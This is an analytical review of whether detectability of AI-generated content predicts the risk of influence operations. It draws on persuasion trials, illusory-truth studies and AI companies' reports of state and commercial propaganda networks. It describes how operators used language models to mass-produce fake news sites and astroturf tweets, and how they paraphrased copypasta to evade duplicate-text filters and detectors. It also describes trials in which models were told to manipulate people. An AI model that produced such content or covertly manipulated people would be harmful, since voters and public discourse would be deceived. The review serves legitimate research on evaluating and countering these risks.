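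Arguments about policy keep much more of their effect when readers think an AI wrote them. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, these readers changed their views roughly 90% as much as readers who thought a human expert was the author. Leaving out people who disbelieved the label gives a figure above 80%, and the lower end of the margin of error is a little over 60%. The experiment had no control group, because all participants read an argument. Some of the shift may reflect people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, in which case the true share would be lower.

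Under the exposure formula, content that 10% of viewers recognise has nine times the effect of content that 90% recognise if none of the effect survives recognition, about 2.2 times if 37% survives, and about 1.1 times if 90% survives. A detection score is therefore moderately informative about a fake confession and nearly useless for a written argument. The published accounts don't give enough detail to calculate the share that survives for a politician's reputation, but the failure of the fact-checks in the Pelosi and Buma experiment suggests that it can be large.

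It is much less clear how long these effects last. Most of the researchers measured opinions within minutes. Only Hameleers and colleagues followed a politician's standing for a week, and most of the damage disappeared in that time. None of the experiments tested whether the effect fades faster among people who knew the content was fake. If it does, the shares above overstate how much of the effect would remain by polling day.

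Recognised content didn't backfire on average in any of these experiments, so none of them found a negative E_r. But participants learned only that the content was AI-made, fake or misleading, not that a foreign government or a gas company had paid for it. The experiments therefore don't measure how people react to learning who is behind the content. Readers of the audit post in the cable campaign might not care that a language model wrote it but be furious to learn who ordered it.

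## Experiments that measure changes of opinion directly

Evaluators can measure whether content changes people's opinions instead of asking them who wrote it. They usually assign people at random to see a message or not, then compare the two groups' average answers. The difference is the persuasion effect. If people who read an argument average 58 on a 100-point scale of agreement and the control group averages 50, the effect is 8 points. Researchers have run such experiments on AI text since GPT-2, and the results often differ from what one would expect from a detection test.

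### Articles by GPT-2 and GPT-3

Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, concluded from three experiments that people were largely unable to tell GPT-2's news stories from human ones. Readers' party loyalties affected how credible they found a story, but reading it did little to change their views on foreign policy. Inferring a high risk from people's inability to detect the stories would therefore have been a mistake here, at least if the feared harm was a change of policy views.

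Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times* points out that the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm, was trying in 2016 to strengthen attitudes that people already held. A survey that looks for changed views could miss this effect.

An experiment with GPT-3 had a very different result. Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University, Michael Tomz of Stanford and three colleagues started with six real propaganda articles from covert campaigns, probably aligned with the Russian or Iranian state. According to Stanford HAI's *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), the researchers' own summary, they made AI versions of each article by showing GPT-3 three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, adding a sentence or two containing the original's main point, and having it write three articles on the topic. They then recruited 8,221 Americans, who each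 rated four of the six main points without reading anything and the other two after reading an article on each.

According to Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* (2024), about a quarter of people agreed with the propaganda's claims without reading an article. Agreement was 47% after reading the real propaganda and 43% after reading GPT-3's, gains of roughly 22 and 18 percentage points. It reached nearly 53% when people edited the prompts and discarded articles that missed the intended point. They chose articles for their argument rather than for sounding human.

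Detectability doesn't explain the difference in effect between the two models very well. In the experiment described earlier that tested both, people were only 8 percentage points worse at identifying the author with GPT-3 than with GPT-2. That change seems too small to explain why the effect rose from almost nothing to 18 points.

The questions probably matter more. One of the six claims was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. Few Americans probably had a firm opinion about that, and an article asserting it may have been the only information they had. A view on what the country should do about North Korea rests on much more than one story. Goldstein also expects AI propaganda to have less effect on decisions like which candidate to vote for, because most people have already made up their minds.

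*Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) describes research on a Russian-backed site that published far more with AI tools, while its articles remained as credible and persuasive as before. Neither a detection score nor the effect of a single article would reflect this increase in output.

### Conversations in which people knew about the AI

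GPT-2 and GPT-3 are now mostly of historical interest, and researchers have moved from studying articles to studying conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest trials, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging two to ten rounds of messages with the model.

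The consent form said that the study might involve a conversation with an AI model, so most participants probably knew or guessed that they were talking to one. Even so, compared with the control group, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.62 points, xAI's Grok-3 by 9.05, GPT-4.5 by 10.51 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o by 11.76. In the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues predicted would be most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

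Everyone received the same notice about AI, so disclosure can't explain why one version of GPT-4o was so much more persuasive than another. The best predictor of persuasion was how much information the model supplied. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points.

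Training could also make a weak model much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A propagandist could do the same with modest resources, and a detection test isn't designed to measure the improvement.

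More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but didn't become clearly more persuasive.

Many operators publish posts and never hold a conversation, so the results for participants who only read a 200-word message may be more relevant to them. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.94 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) for GPT-4.5, which implies that the messages alone had an effect of about 7 points.

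In experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, Lin and colleagues had AI agents try to persuade voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the agents succeeded by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran trials with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with the company's Gemini 3 Pro, while a control group turned over cards with one-sided arguments. The researchers described the investment and health trials as tests of AI-powered platforms, and afterwards asked people in all three areas to rate "the AI chatbot". They kept the model's goal secret until the end. The trials resemble an influence operation whose targets know they are talking to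 an AI but don't know its purpose.

The model had one of two sets of instructions. One gave it a side to argue for and told it not to deceive anyone, while the other told it to use manipulative tactics. The table gives the share of people who switched to the model's side after starting out on the other one, calculated from the published counts:

| Topic | Cards only | AI with a goal | AI told to manipulate |
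|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Participants in the investment and health trials knew they were talking to an AI, but its advantage over the cards when it had only a goal ranged from 27 points to zero. The health cards were unusually persuasive, which may explain part of the difference. On public policy, people who had talked to the AI were also somewhat more willing to sign a petition (39% and 40%, compared with 34% for the cards). Slightly more of them offered to donate money, but that difference could be due to chance.

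These trials also measured another possible proxy, how often the model used manipulative tactics. In the policy conversations, software found such tactics in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them and 8.8% of replies from the other, yet the two persuaded about equally many people. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, and some other tactics with more. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that evaluators need to measure the tactics and the outcome separately, and the same reasoning applies to detectability. The trials didn't test how useful the model would be for producing campaign material, so they cover only part of what an operator might do with it.

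### Detection and persuasion in the same people

A direct test of the proxy would measure whether people recognise an AI and how much those same people's opinions change. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the conversation trials that come closest to this, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

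Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with either current AI models or other humans. The human partners included members of the public, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The AI was more persuasive than every group of humans. It shifted political opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group.

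To find out why, the researchers limited some of the AI models to short messages written at human speed. They also let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Effect on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 8.3 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 9.7 points |
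| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | about 9.7 points |
| AI without limits | 294 | under 1 second | 13.9 points |

After each conversation, participants rated how human-like their partner seemed. The restricted AI scored 7.5 points higher than the unrestricted one on a 100-point scale, but was 4.2 points less persuasive. Ranking the two by how human they seemed would therefore have put them in the wrong order of persuasiveness. The unrestricted AI was the most persuasive partner even though it produced 294 words in under a second, far faster than a person could.

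This doesn't mean that seeming human makes an AI less persuasive, because the restrictions also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants thought the arguments were weaker and said they learned less. The loss of information presumably outweighed anything the AI gained by seeming human. To isolate the effect of seeming human, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the arguments the same.

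A rating of human-likeness isn't a detection score, because someone can find a chatbot very human-like and still know it is a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues chose not to ask participants whether they thought their partner was an AI. Most participants had several conversations, and the question could have affected the later ones. The researchers could have asked after the last conversation, but the answers would still be hard to interpret, because people who dislike an argument may be quicker to call its author a bot.

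The label experiments in the previous section avoid that problem by assigning beliefs about authorship at random, and they suggest that knowing an AI wrote an argument reduces its effect by a point or two at most on average. The differences between persuaders were larger. The AI's lead over ordinary people was 8.2 points, and removing its limits made a difference of 4.2 points. Ranking systems by detectability fails if differences like these far outweigh the differences in p, as they seem to for political arguments in text. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, in *Can AI persuade us?*, use the term "recognition-behaviour gap" for the possibility that recognising AI content doesn't protect people from its influence.

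Participants also had trouble noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. So even a participant who recognized the AI might not have known which of its claims to reject.

### Would anyone pay attention outside a study?

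The main objection to all these experiments is that researchers paid participants for their attention. People scrolling through a feed can stop reading an article after three words, and they don't have to answer a chatbot. In the Meta advertising test described earlier, only about 0.9% of the people who saw the offer typed at least two messages to the bot. If the bot had shifted each of their opinions by 10 points, the average effect across everyone who saw the offer would have been about 0.09 points.

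In the 2025 trials, participants earned their fee after two rounds of messages but continued for seven on average, over about nine minutes, which suggests they found the conversation interesting. But they had already signed up for a paid survey, so this is better evidence that people will continue a conversation than that they would start one.

Another reply is that many people start such conversations without being paid. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots each week, and some of them discuss politics. Campaigns and covert operations also reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters. This is a better reply, but an operator doesn't control what a popular chatbot tells its users, and still has to persuade strangers to answer a text message. Tomz adds that small effects can matter because elections are often close.

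The objection is a strong one against estimates that multiply a laboratory effect by a country's population. Hackenburg and colleagues accept in both papers that long, informative conversations may be hard to reproduce outside a survey. But the objection doesn't make detectability a better proxy, since detection tests also pay people to look at content they might otherwise ignore.

Detectability could still reduce the risk if it affects what people read. People might scroll past a post because it looks AI-made, and its persuasiveness to attentive readers would then hardly matter. None of these trials can rule that out, because participants had to take in at least part of the message. To test it, researchers would need to put versions of the same argument that are and aren't recognisable as AI-made into a real feed and count how many people stop to read each one.

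### How long the changes last

A month after one of the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. The 2026 researchers contacted participants again that September, and 2,782 people from the opinion experiments answered, typically ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (uncertainty interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

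These results also reduce another doubt about paid participants, that they might just say what researchers want to hear, because people are unlikely to keep that up for ten months. But about six sevenths of the AI's effect had gone by then. That might not matter to an operator who wants to influence a vote next week, but one who wants to change a country's attitudes over several years would have to do more than hold one conversation with each person.

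Changes in behaviour can fade too. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI and professional fundraisers ask people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. When the researchers offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

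There is less evidence about how long the effects of AI articles last. The GPT-3 experiment measured agreement immediately after people had read a single article on each topic, and the researchers expect propaganda to work better when people see it repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues also leave open whether further conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

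## Experiments on repeated exposure

An influence operation rarely relies on a single post. The firm in the cable campaign could have its 200 accounts repeat the false claim about the hospital for months, so that a voter sees it many times in slightly different words. Detection tests and many persuasion trials measure how people respond to one item at a time, so they miss effects that build up with repeated exposure.

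Even a viewer who is good at spotting AI text will miss some of it. If a voter recognises 90% of the firm's posts as AI-made and sees ten of them, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, assuming each post is an independent test. Seeing ten posts may also make the claim feel familiar, and therefore true, or suggest that many local people believe it. It could instead put the voter on guard. Psychologists have studied such effects for nearly 50 years, mostly with sentences written by people.

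### The illusory truth effect

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave people 60 plausible but obscure statements and had them rate their confidence that each was true or false. One true statement was that lithium is the lightest metal, and one false statement was that the capybara is the largest marsupial (it is a rodent). Participants did the task twice more, at two-week intervals, and some of the statements appeared in every session. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, whether true or false, but not for the others. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, in which encountering a statement makes it seem truer later.

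Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, describe the design that has since become standard:

1. Participants read a set of statements, often while doing an unrelated task such as sorting them by topic.
2. They wait, for anything from no time at all to several weeks.
3. They rate the truth of a mixture of statements they have already seen and new ones.
4. The researchers compare the ratings of the repeated statements with those of the new ones.

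Researchers usually rotate the statements, so that those new to some participants are repeats for others. The difference then can't be due to one set being more plausible to begin with.

The most common explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. This shortcut is often sensible because most of what people hear is true, but it fails when all the repetition comes from one source. The explanation doesn't depend on who wrote the sentence, so the effect should also occur with AI text. This is an extrapolation, though, because the evidence on trivia, headlines and warnings comes almost entirely from claims that people wrote.

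In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After they corrected for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, repetition raised perceived truth by an average of 0.37 standard deviations (interval 0.30 to 0.44). The effect was 0.17 for news headlines (0.01 to 0.34), compared with 0.41 for standard statements such as trivia. One possible reason for the difference is that researchers who used headlines often didn't choose ambiguous ones. Another is that readers may be warier of anything that looks like social media.

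Even an effect of 0.17 isn't negligible compared with the effects of labels. In experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, an "AI-generated" banner reduced belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. Seeing a headline once before might be enough to cancel that reduction, although the two figures come from different experiments with different measures.

### More repetitions and longer delays

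*The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) tested how far the effect grows with repetition. In the second experiment, 57 people spent over an hour reading trivia statements, each shown between one and 27 times. A week later, they rated the truth of these and new statements on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Times seen a week earlier | Average truth rating |
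|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.26 |
| 9 | 4.78 |
| 18 | 4.72 |
| 27 | 4.87 |

The first exposure added 0.62 points, and the next 26 together added 0.61. Hassan and Barber describe the growth as logarithmic, meaning each repetition adds less than the last. On these figures, an operator gains about 17 points in total by showing a claim once to each of 27 people, but 1.2 by showing it 27 times to the same person. Reaching more people therefore matters more than repeating the claim, though it may be easier to show it again to existing followers than to find new ones.

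The statements in that experiment were dull facts, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, and nobody seemed to be promoting them. Repetition can work less well when the motive is visible. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback, who took an interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme and inserted the claim that microcredits had reduced poverty up to seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers trust the founder less and suspect an attempt to persuade them, which in turn lowered their belief in the claim. Readers who notice an attempt to persuade them can therefore protect themselves without knowing whether an AI wrote the text.

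The effect of repetition fades slowly. Henderson and colleagues tested people immediately and after a day, a week and a month. Across all four tests, the 567 people in the analysis gave repeated statements an average of 4.52 on a seven-point scale and new ones 4.14. The gap shrank as the delay grew but was still there after a month. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.46 when the test came straight after the first reading and 0.25 when it came more than a week later, but no steady decline once they allowed for other differences between the studies they analyzed.

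### People who know better

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and three colleagues tested whether repeating a statement makes it more believable even to people who know the right answer. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* reanalyses their second experiment, in which 39 people judged 176 statements true or false. Half the statements were about things most people know, such as which ocean is the largest, and half were about obscure facts. Participants had already read half of each kind.

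Repetition made statements seem truer even when participants knew better. Fazio and colleagues call this "knowledge neglect", meaning that people have the right answer in memory but don't always use it when a sentence is easy to process. This suggests that people who can spot AI content may not always use that ability when it would help them.

Political commitment doesn't remove the effect either. In *Repeating aids believing*, Schwarz, Jiang and colleagues describe experiments with 172 people, most of whom strongly endorsed climate science. A single repetition made climate-sceptic claims seem truer to them, even when they later identified the claims as sceptical.

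Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, used actual fake-news headlines from the 2016 American election instead of trivia, and presented them as they had looked on Facebook. Seeing a headline once made people rate it as more accurate, both later in the same session and a week later. Belief in these headlines was low overall, but repetition raised it even for stories labelled as disputed by fact-checkers.

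Ye and colleagues report that labels explicitly calling information false eliminated the effect of repetition in an experiment where "disputed" labels had little impact. Across 40 results in which participants had some cue that a statement was false, the average effect was −0.18, meaning that people found repeated statements slightly less true than new ones. The reversal was larger (−0.73) when the cue concerned the source, for example when participants learned that every statement in a woman's voice was false.

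This gives the reassurance some support. If readers recognised an AI system's posts and treated it as a source that is always wrong, repetition could work against the operator. But Altay and Gilardi found that readers take AI authorship as only a weak sign of unreliability, so recognising it probably has an effect closer to a "disputed" label than a "false" one. None of the cues Ye and colleagues list identified a statement as AI-written, so this comparison is a guess.

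The effect of repetition also depends on people's frame of mind when they first see a claim. In two experiments with 575 people, Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, asked some participants to rate how interesting a set of headlines was and others to rate how truthful it was. Those who had rated interest later judged the headlines more accurate than new ones, but those who had rated truthfulness did not. A detection test also asks people to scrutinise each item, though for a different reason, so its participants may be less affected by repetition than they would be when scrolling through a feed.

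Researchers disagree about whether repetition makes wildly implausible claims more believable. Ye and colleagues say it doesn't do so reliably. Hassan and Barber cite an experiment in which it did, using statements such as "The earth is a perfect square". *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) also cites evidence that it does. A small rise from near-total disbelief would still leave most people unconvinced, but operators can avoid this limit by choosing a plausible claim, such as the one about the hospital.

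Repetition can make a claim seem truer without changing what people intend to do. In an experiment reported in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, people who had seen false anti-vaccine headlines several times rated them 0.33 standard deviations more accurate than people who had seen them once, but the two groups' intentions to get vaccinated were no different. Repetition may have more effect on how widely a claim spreads, since *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation* links the rise in perceived accuracy to people's willingness to share.

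### Many accounts and many wordings

Operators often post the same message word for word from many accounts, a tactic known as copypasta. A language model can write a different version for each account. Readers might then think that many people had independently reached the same view, and platforms that search for duplicate text might miss the posts.

Experiments with human-written headlines give little reason to expect varied wording to make a claim more believable. In *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, Pillai and Fazio ran three experiments with 718 people, using true headlines about events such as a hacker's attempt to poison a Florida city's water supply. In the last experiment, participants saw some headlines three times in the same words, beside a photo of the same person, and others in three different wordings, each beside a photo of a different person. They then rated each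 headline's truth from 1 to 6 and estimated what share of social media users would believe it.

| Headline | Truth rating | Estimated share who would believe it |
|---|---|---|
| New | 3.64 | 56.2% |
| Repeated by one person, same words | 3.81 | 60.0% |
| Repeated by three people, different words | 3.82 | 59.9% |

One persistent person created as strong an impression of agreement as three people did. Participants remembered only vaguely who had shared what. On average, they guessed that 1.8 people had shared each headline that came from one person, and that 2.1 had shared each headline that came from three. Pillai and Fazio suggest that agreement might matter more if people saw a claim more than three times or heard it from friends.

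Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, ran a similar comparison with AI text. They collected copypasta from two American disinformation campaigns on Twitter and used GPT-3.5 to reword it. #StopTheSteal spread false claims about the 2020 presidential election, and #Plandemic the false claim that elites were using COVID-19 to gain money and power. Each of 1,200 Americans read a short feed about each campaign. For 401 people, seven of the ten posts were AI paraphrases of one message, and for 405, those seven were identical copies. A control group read other posts.

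Participants rated their belief in an exact post, a related claim and the campaign's broad story, all on six-point scales. They also estimated how widely other people accepted the story and said how likely they were to share a post. These consensus and sharing measures had their own scales. The table gives the difference from the control group, with the margin of error in brackets.

| Outcome | AI paraphrases | Identical copies |
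|---|---|---|
| Belief in the exact post | 0.13 (−0.02 to 0.29) | 0.01 (−0.15 to 0.16) |
| Belief in a related claim | 0.05 (−0.08 to 0.18) | 0.13 (0.00 to 0.26) |
| Belief in the broad story | 0.02 (−0.11 to 0.15) | 0.08 (−0.05 to 0.21) |
| Perceived consensus | 1.73 (0.25 to 3.21) | 1.20 (−0.28 to 2.68) |
| Willingness to share | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.06) | −0.19 (−0.30 to −0.08) |

Neither version clearly increased belief across all participants. The AI paraphrases made the false story seem more widely accepted, while the identical copies had no clear effect on this. But the difference between the two versions was only 0.53 and could well be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that AI wording is better at faking a consensus. The copies made people less willing to share, and the paraphrases didn't, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either.

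Some effects appeared only in subgroups. The AI paraphrases raised belief in the exact post by 0.30 points more among Republicans than among Democrats, with a margin of error from almost zero to 0.60. Their effect on perceived consensus was also larger among Republicans, and among people who knew less about the topic. Dash and colleagues hadn't planned these comparisons and made many of them, so some may be flukes. If the party difference is real, the paraphrases worked best on people already sympathetic, since Republicans in the control group believed the posts more than Democrats did (3.93 against 2.01). That would suit an operator who wants to activate supporters rather than convert opponents.

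The experiment may understate what a long campaign could achieve. Participants saw all the posts in one sitting, but Dash and colleagues cite evidence that repetition has a larger effect when spread over time. Many participants already knew the claims well. They also didn't rate a mixture of new and repeated claims, as people do in the standard design, and the lack of a mixture can hide the illusory truth effect.

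Participants noticed that somebody was trying to persuade them, rating this intention above 5 out of 6 for both versions. When Dash and colleagues asked them to recall the posts, some who had seen identical copies answered that the messages were copied and pasted. Identical wording is thus one of the few signs of a hidden organiser that an ordinary reader can see, and paraphrasing removes it. A test that shows posts one at a time can't measure this advantage of paraphrasing, because readers can notice copying only when they see several posts together.

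Paraphrasing could also help posts stay online. The AI versions used a vocabulary about 44% more varied than the originals, which makes them harder to catch with filters that look for similar text. Dash and colleagues also tried several AI-text detectors, and most did little better than guessing. The researchers didn't test whether people could tell the paraphrases from the originals.

### Repeated deepfakes and AI images

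Survey evidence suggests that people are more likely to believe deepfakes they have come across before. *Social media news use amplifies the illusory truth effects of viral deepfakes* (Ahmed, Bee and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in eight countries. A sponsored article in Times Higher Education, *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe it* (2025), gives the number of participants as 8,070. One of the deepfakes was about Kim Kardashian supposedly manipulating people online for money. According to NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims*, the pattern was stronger among people who relied mainly on social media for news, and higher cognitive ability didn't protect them.

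The titles of both articles state that repetition causes belief, but a survey of this kind can't establish that. The researchers compared people who had come across a deepfake before with people who hadn't, and didn't randomly assign who saw it. Someone who found the Kardashian video convincing may be more likely to remember it. People who follow celebrity gossip may also be more likely both to see such a video and to believe it.

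By contrast, the Pelosi and Buma experiment controlled how often people watched a deepfake. Petrova reports that a second viewing further damaged Pelosi's reputation but didn't make the claims in the videos more believable. The speeches were wildly out of character, so repetition may have failed to increase belief because the claims were implausible, rather than because of anything special about video. The experiment also suggests that repetition can further damage a target's reputation even when it doesn't make the fake more believable.

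For still images, repetition seems to affect detection itself. TPS-IL describes an experiment in which Tel Aviv University researchers showed people real photographs and AI-generated images, then showed the same images again among new ones. The researchers concluded that seeing an image repeatedly makes it seem more real. If this holds in ordinary feeds, p falls as an image circulates, and a detection test that shows each image once will overestimate p for an operator who keeps posting the same images.

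## What investigations of real operations show

An operator who posts the same image every day gains nothing from the repetition if nobody follows the account. Experiments can't show how often that happens, because researchers make sure that participants see the material. AI companies, platforms and research firms publish reports on the influence operations they uncover, usually with some description of the content, the accounts that posted it and the audience it reached. These reports are the best available evidence on R, the reach term in the exposure formula, and they help show whether operators are short of convincing content or short of an audience.

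### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate the operations they find on a scale from Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale*, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020. Ben Nimmo, an investigator who has worked at the research firm Graphika, sorted operations into six categories by how far they spread:

| Category | What puts an operation there |
|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform |
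| Two | It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it outside social media |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other high-profile people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

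Ben Nimmo based the Breakout Scale only on evidence that investigators can observe as soon as a post appears, because they rarely know what an operation is trying to achieve. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that analysts don't have to measure whether the people targeted behave differently. This makes the scale practical, but a rating measures how far a message travelled and is only a rough indication of its effect on opinions.

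A higher category doesn't necessarily mean a bigger audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) puts a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers at the top of Category Three. It puts a different campaign at the low end of Category Four because African news websites ran its articles, though that campaign had about 3,000 followers on one Facebook page and almost none on three others.

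Companies also apply the scale unevenly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes one operation in Malaysia and another in Bangladesh, both of which used several platforms. Anthropic found no evidence that either reached a wider audience, yet it put the Malaysian one in Category Two and the Bangladeshi one in Category Three. A one-category difference between operations is therefore weak evidence that one had more impact.

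### Six tweets from one prompt

In its "Fish Food" investigation, OpenAI examined Rybar, the Russian network with the large Telegram channel. A user linked to Rybar asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower numbers probably determined the views more than the use of AI to write the text.

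The view and follower counts support this. The popular tweet had at least 2,600 times as many views as the unpopular one, and its account had at least 725 times as many followers. That leaves a factor of less than four to be explained by everything else, such as the wording, the timing and X's promotion of posts that are already doing well.

Among the case reports, this is the closest to a controlled comparison, because the model and the prompt were the same for every tweet. A detection test would presumably have given all six a similar p. Even if recognition removed the whole effect, content that 10% of viewers recognise would have only nine times the effect of content that 90% recognise, with equal reach. That difference would be small compared with differences in reach of a thousandfold or more.

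Six tweets are still a small sample, and they weren't randomly assigned to accounts, so the operators might have given the best one to the biggest account. The comparison also doesn't show how that account gained its 600,000 followers, and years of good content may have helped. Many of those followers probably already favored Russia's version of events, so 150,000 views among them may have changed few minds.

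### Large output and small audiences

A campaign can publish a great deal and reach few people. Anthropic traced one network to a French digital advertising agency, which used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles. The agency supported different political sides in different places, apparently depending on who was paying. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement, and Anthropic put the network in Category Two.

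The articles had so few readers that it hardly mattered whether people could recognise them as AI-written. They might have done better with more time, as Anthropic says it disrupted the network before it could build a genuine audience, although the network had at least four months. Most of its fake accounts dated from June and July 2025, and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards. A better reason for caution about the low readership is that the agency designed the articles to raise the sites' rankings in search engines. People who found them through a search would not necessarily have left likes or comments for Anthropic to count.

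An operator in Kenya put more emphasis on seeming human, asking Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many of the tweets praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Anthropic judged that the model's main value to the operator was volume and the appearance of authenticity. It nevertheless put the campaign in Category One, concluding that the tweets never got beyond fake accounts and local influencers. That is a strong claim, since people who read a tweet without responding leave little trace, but it suggests that authentic-looking text doesn't attract an audience by itself.

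Appealing to an existing public concern doesn't guarantee an audience either. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two campaigns that probably came from China. One blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, which many Americans were already worried about, and linked to real news stories. The other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Neither gained much genuine engagement, and OpenAI put the tariff campaign in Category One.

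Some of the best figures come from an operator's own records. A ChatGPT user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement noted that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, got more than 300 shares or comments. The user also asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the politician Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without its help. On one YouTube channel that used the campaign's hashtag, no video about her had more than four views. The user also recorded that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, so the low numbers are partly due to enforcement rather than readers' disbelief.

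### Was the content too poor, or the audience missing?

Goldstein and colleagues (2023) expected language models to make influence operations cheaper and more persuasive. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) compared such expectations with nine campaigns documented by Graphika and others, and found that AI had made the campaigns faster and larger but their quality stayed low. Typical faults included bad grammar, broken text and stiff synthetic news presenters. Judging by public engagement figures, the campaigns also reached few real people.

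The campaigns may have failed because people could see that the content was bad, as the reassurance implies, or because the operators had no audience, in which case better content would have made little difference. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy suggest that both problems affected one Chinese network, whose posts lacked credibility and whose accounts never became properly established outside X.

Their cases can't separate the two explanations, because poor content and weak engagement nearly always occurred together. The later cases help somewhat. The Kenyan operator and the French agency had a capable model but still found few readers, and the six Rybar tweets had very different audiences though they came from the same source. Both results are easier to explain if reach was the main constraint.

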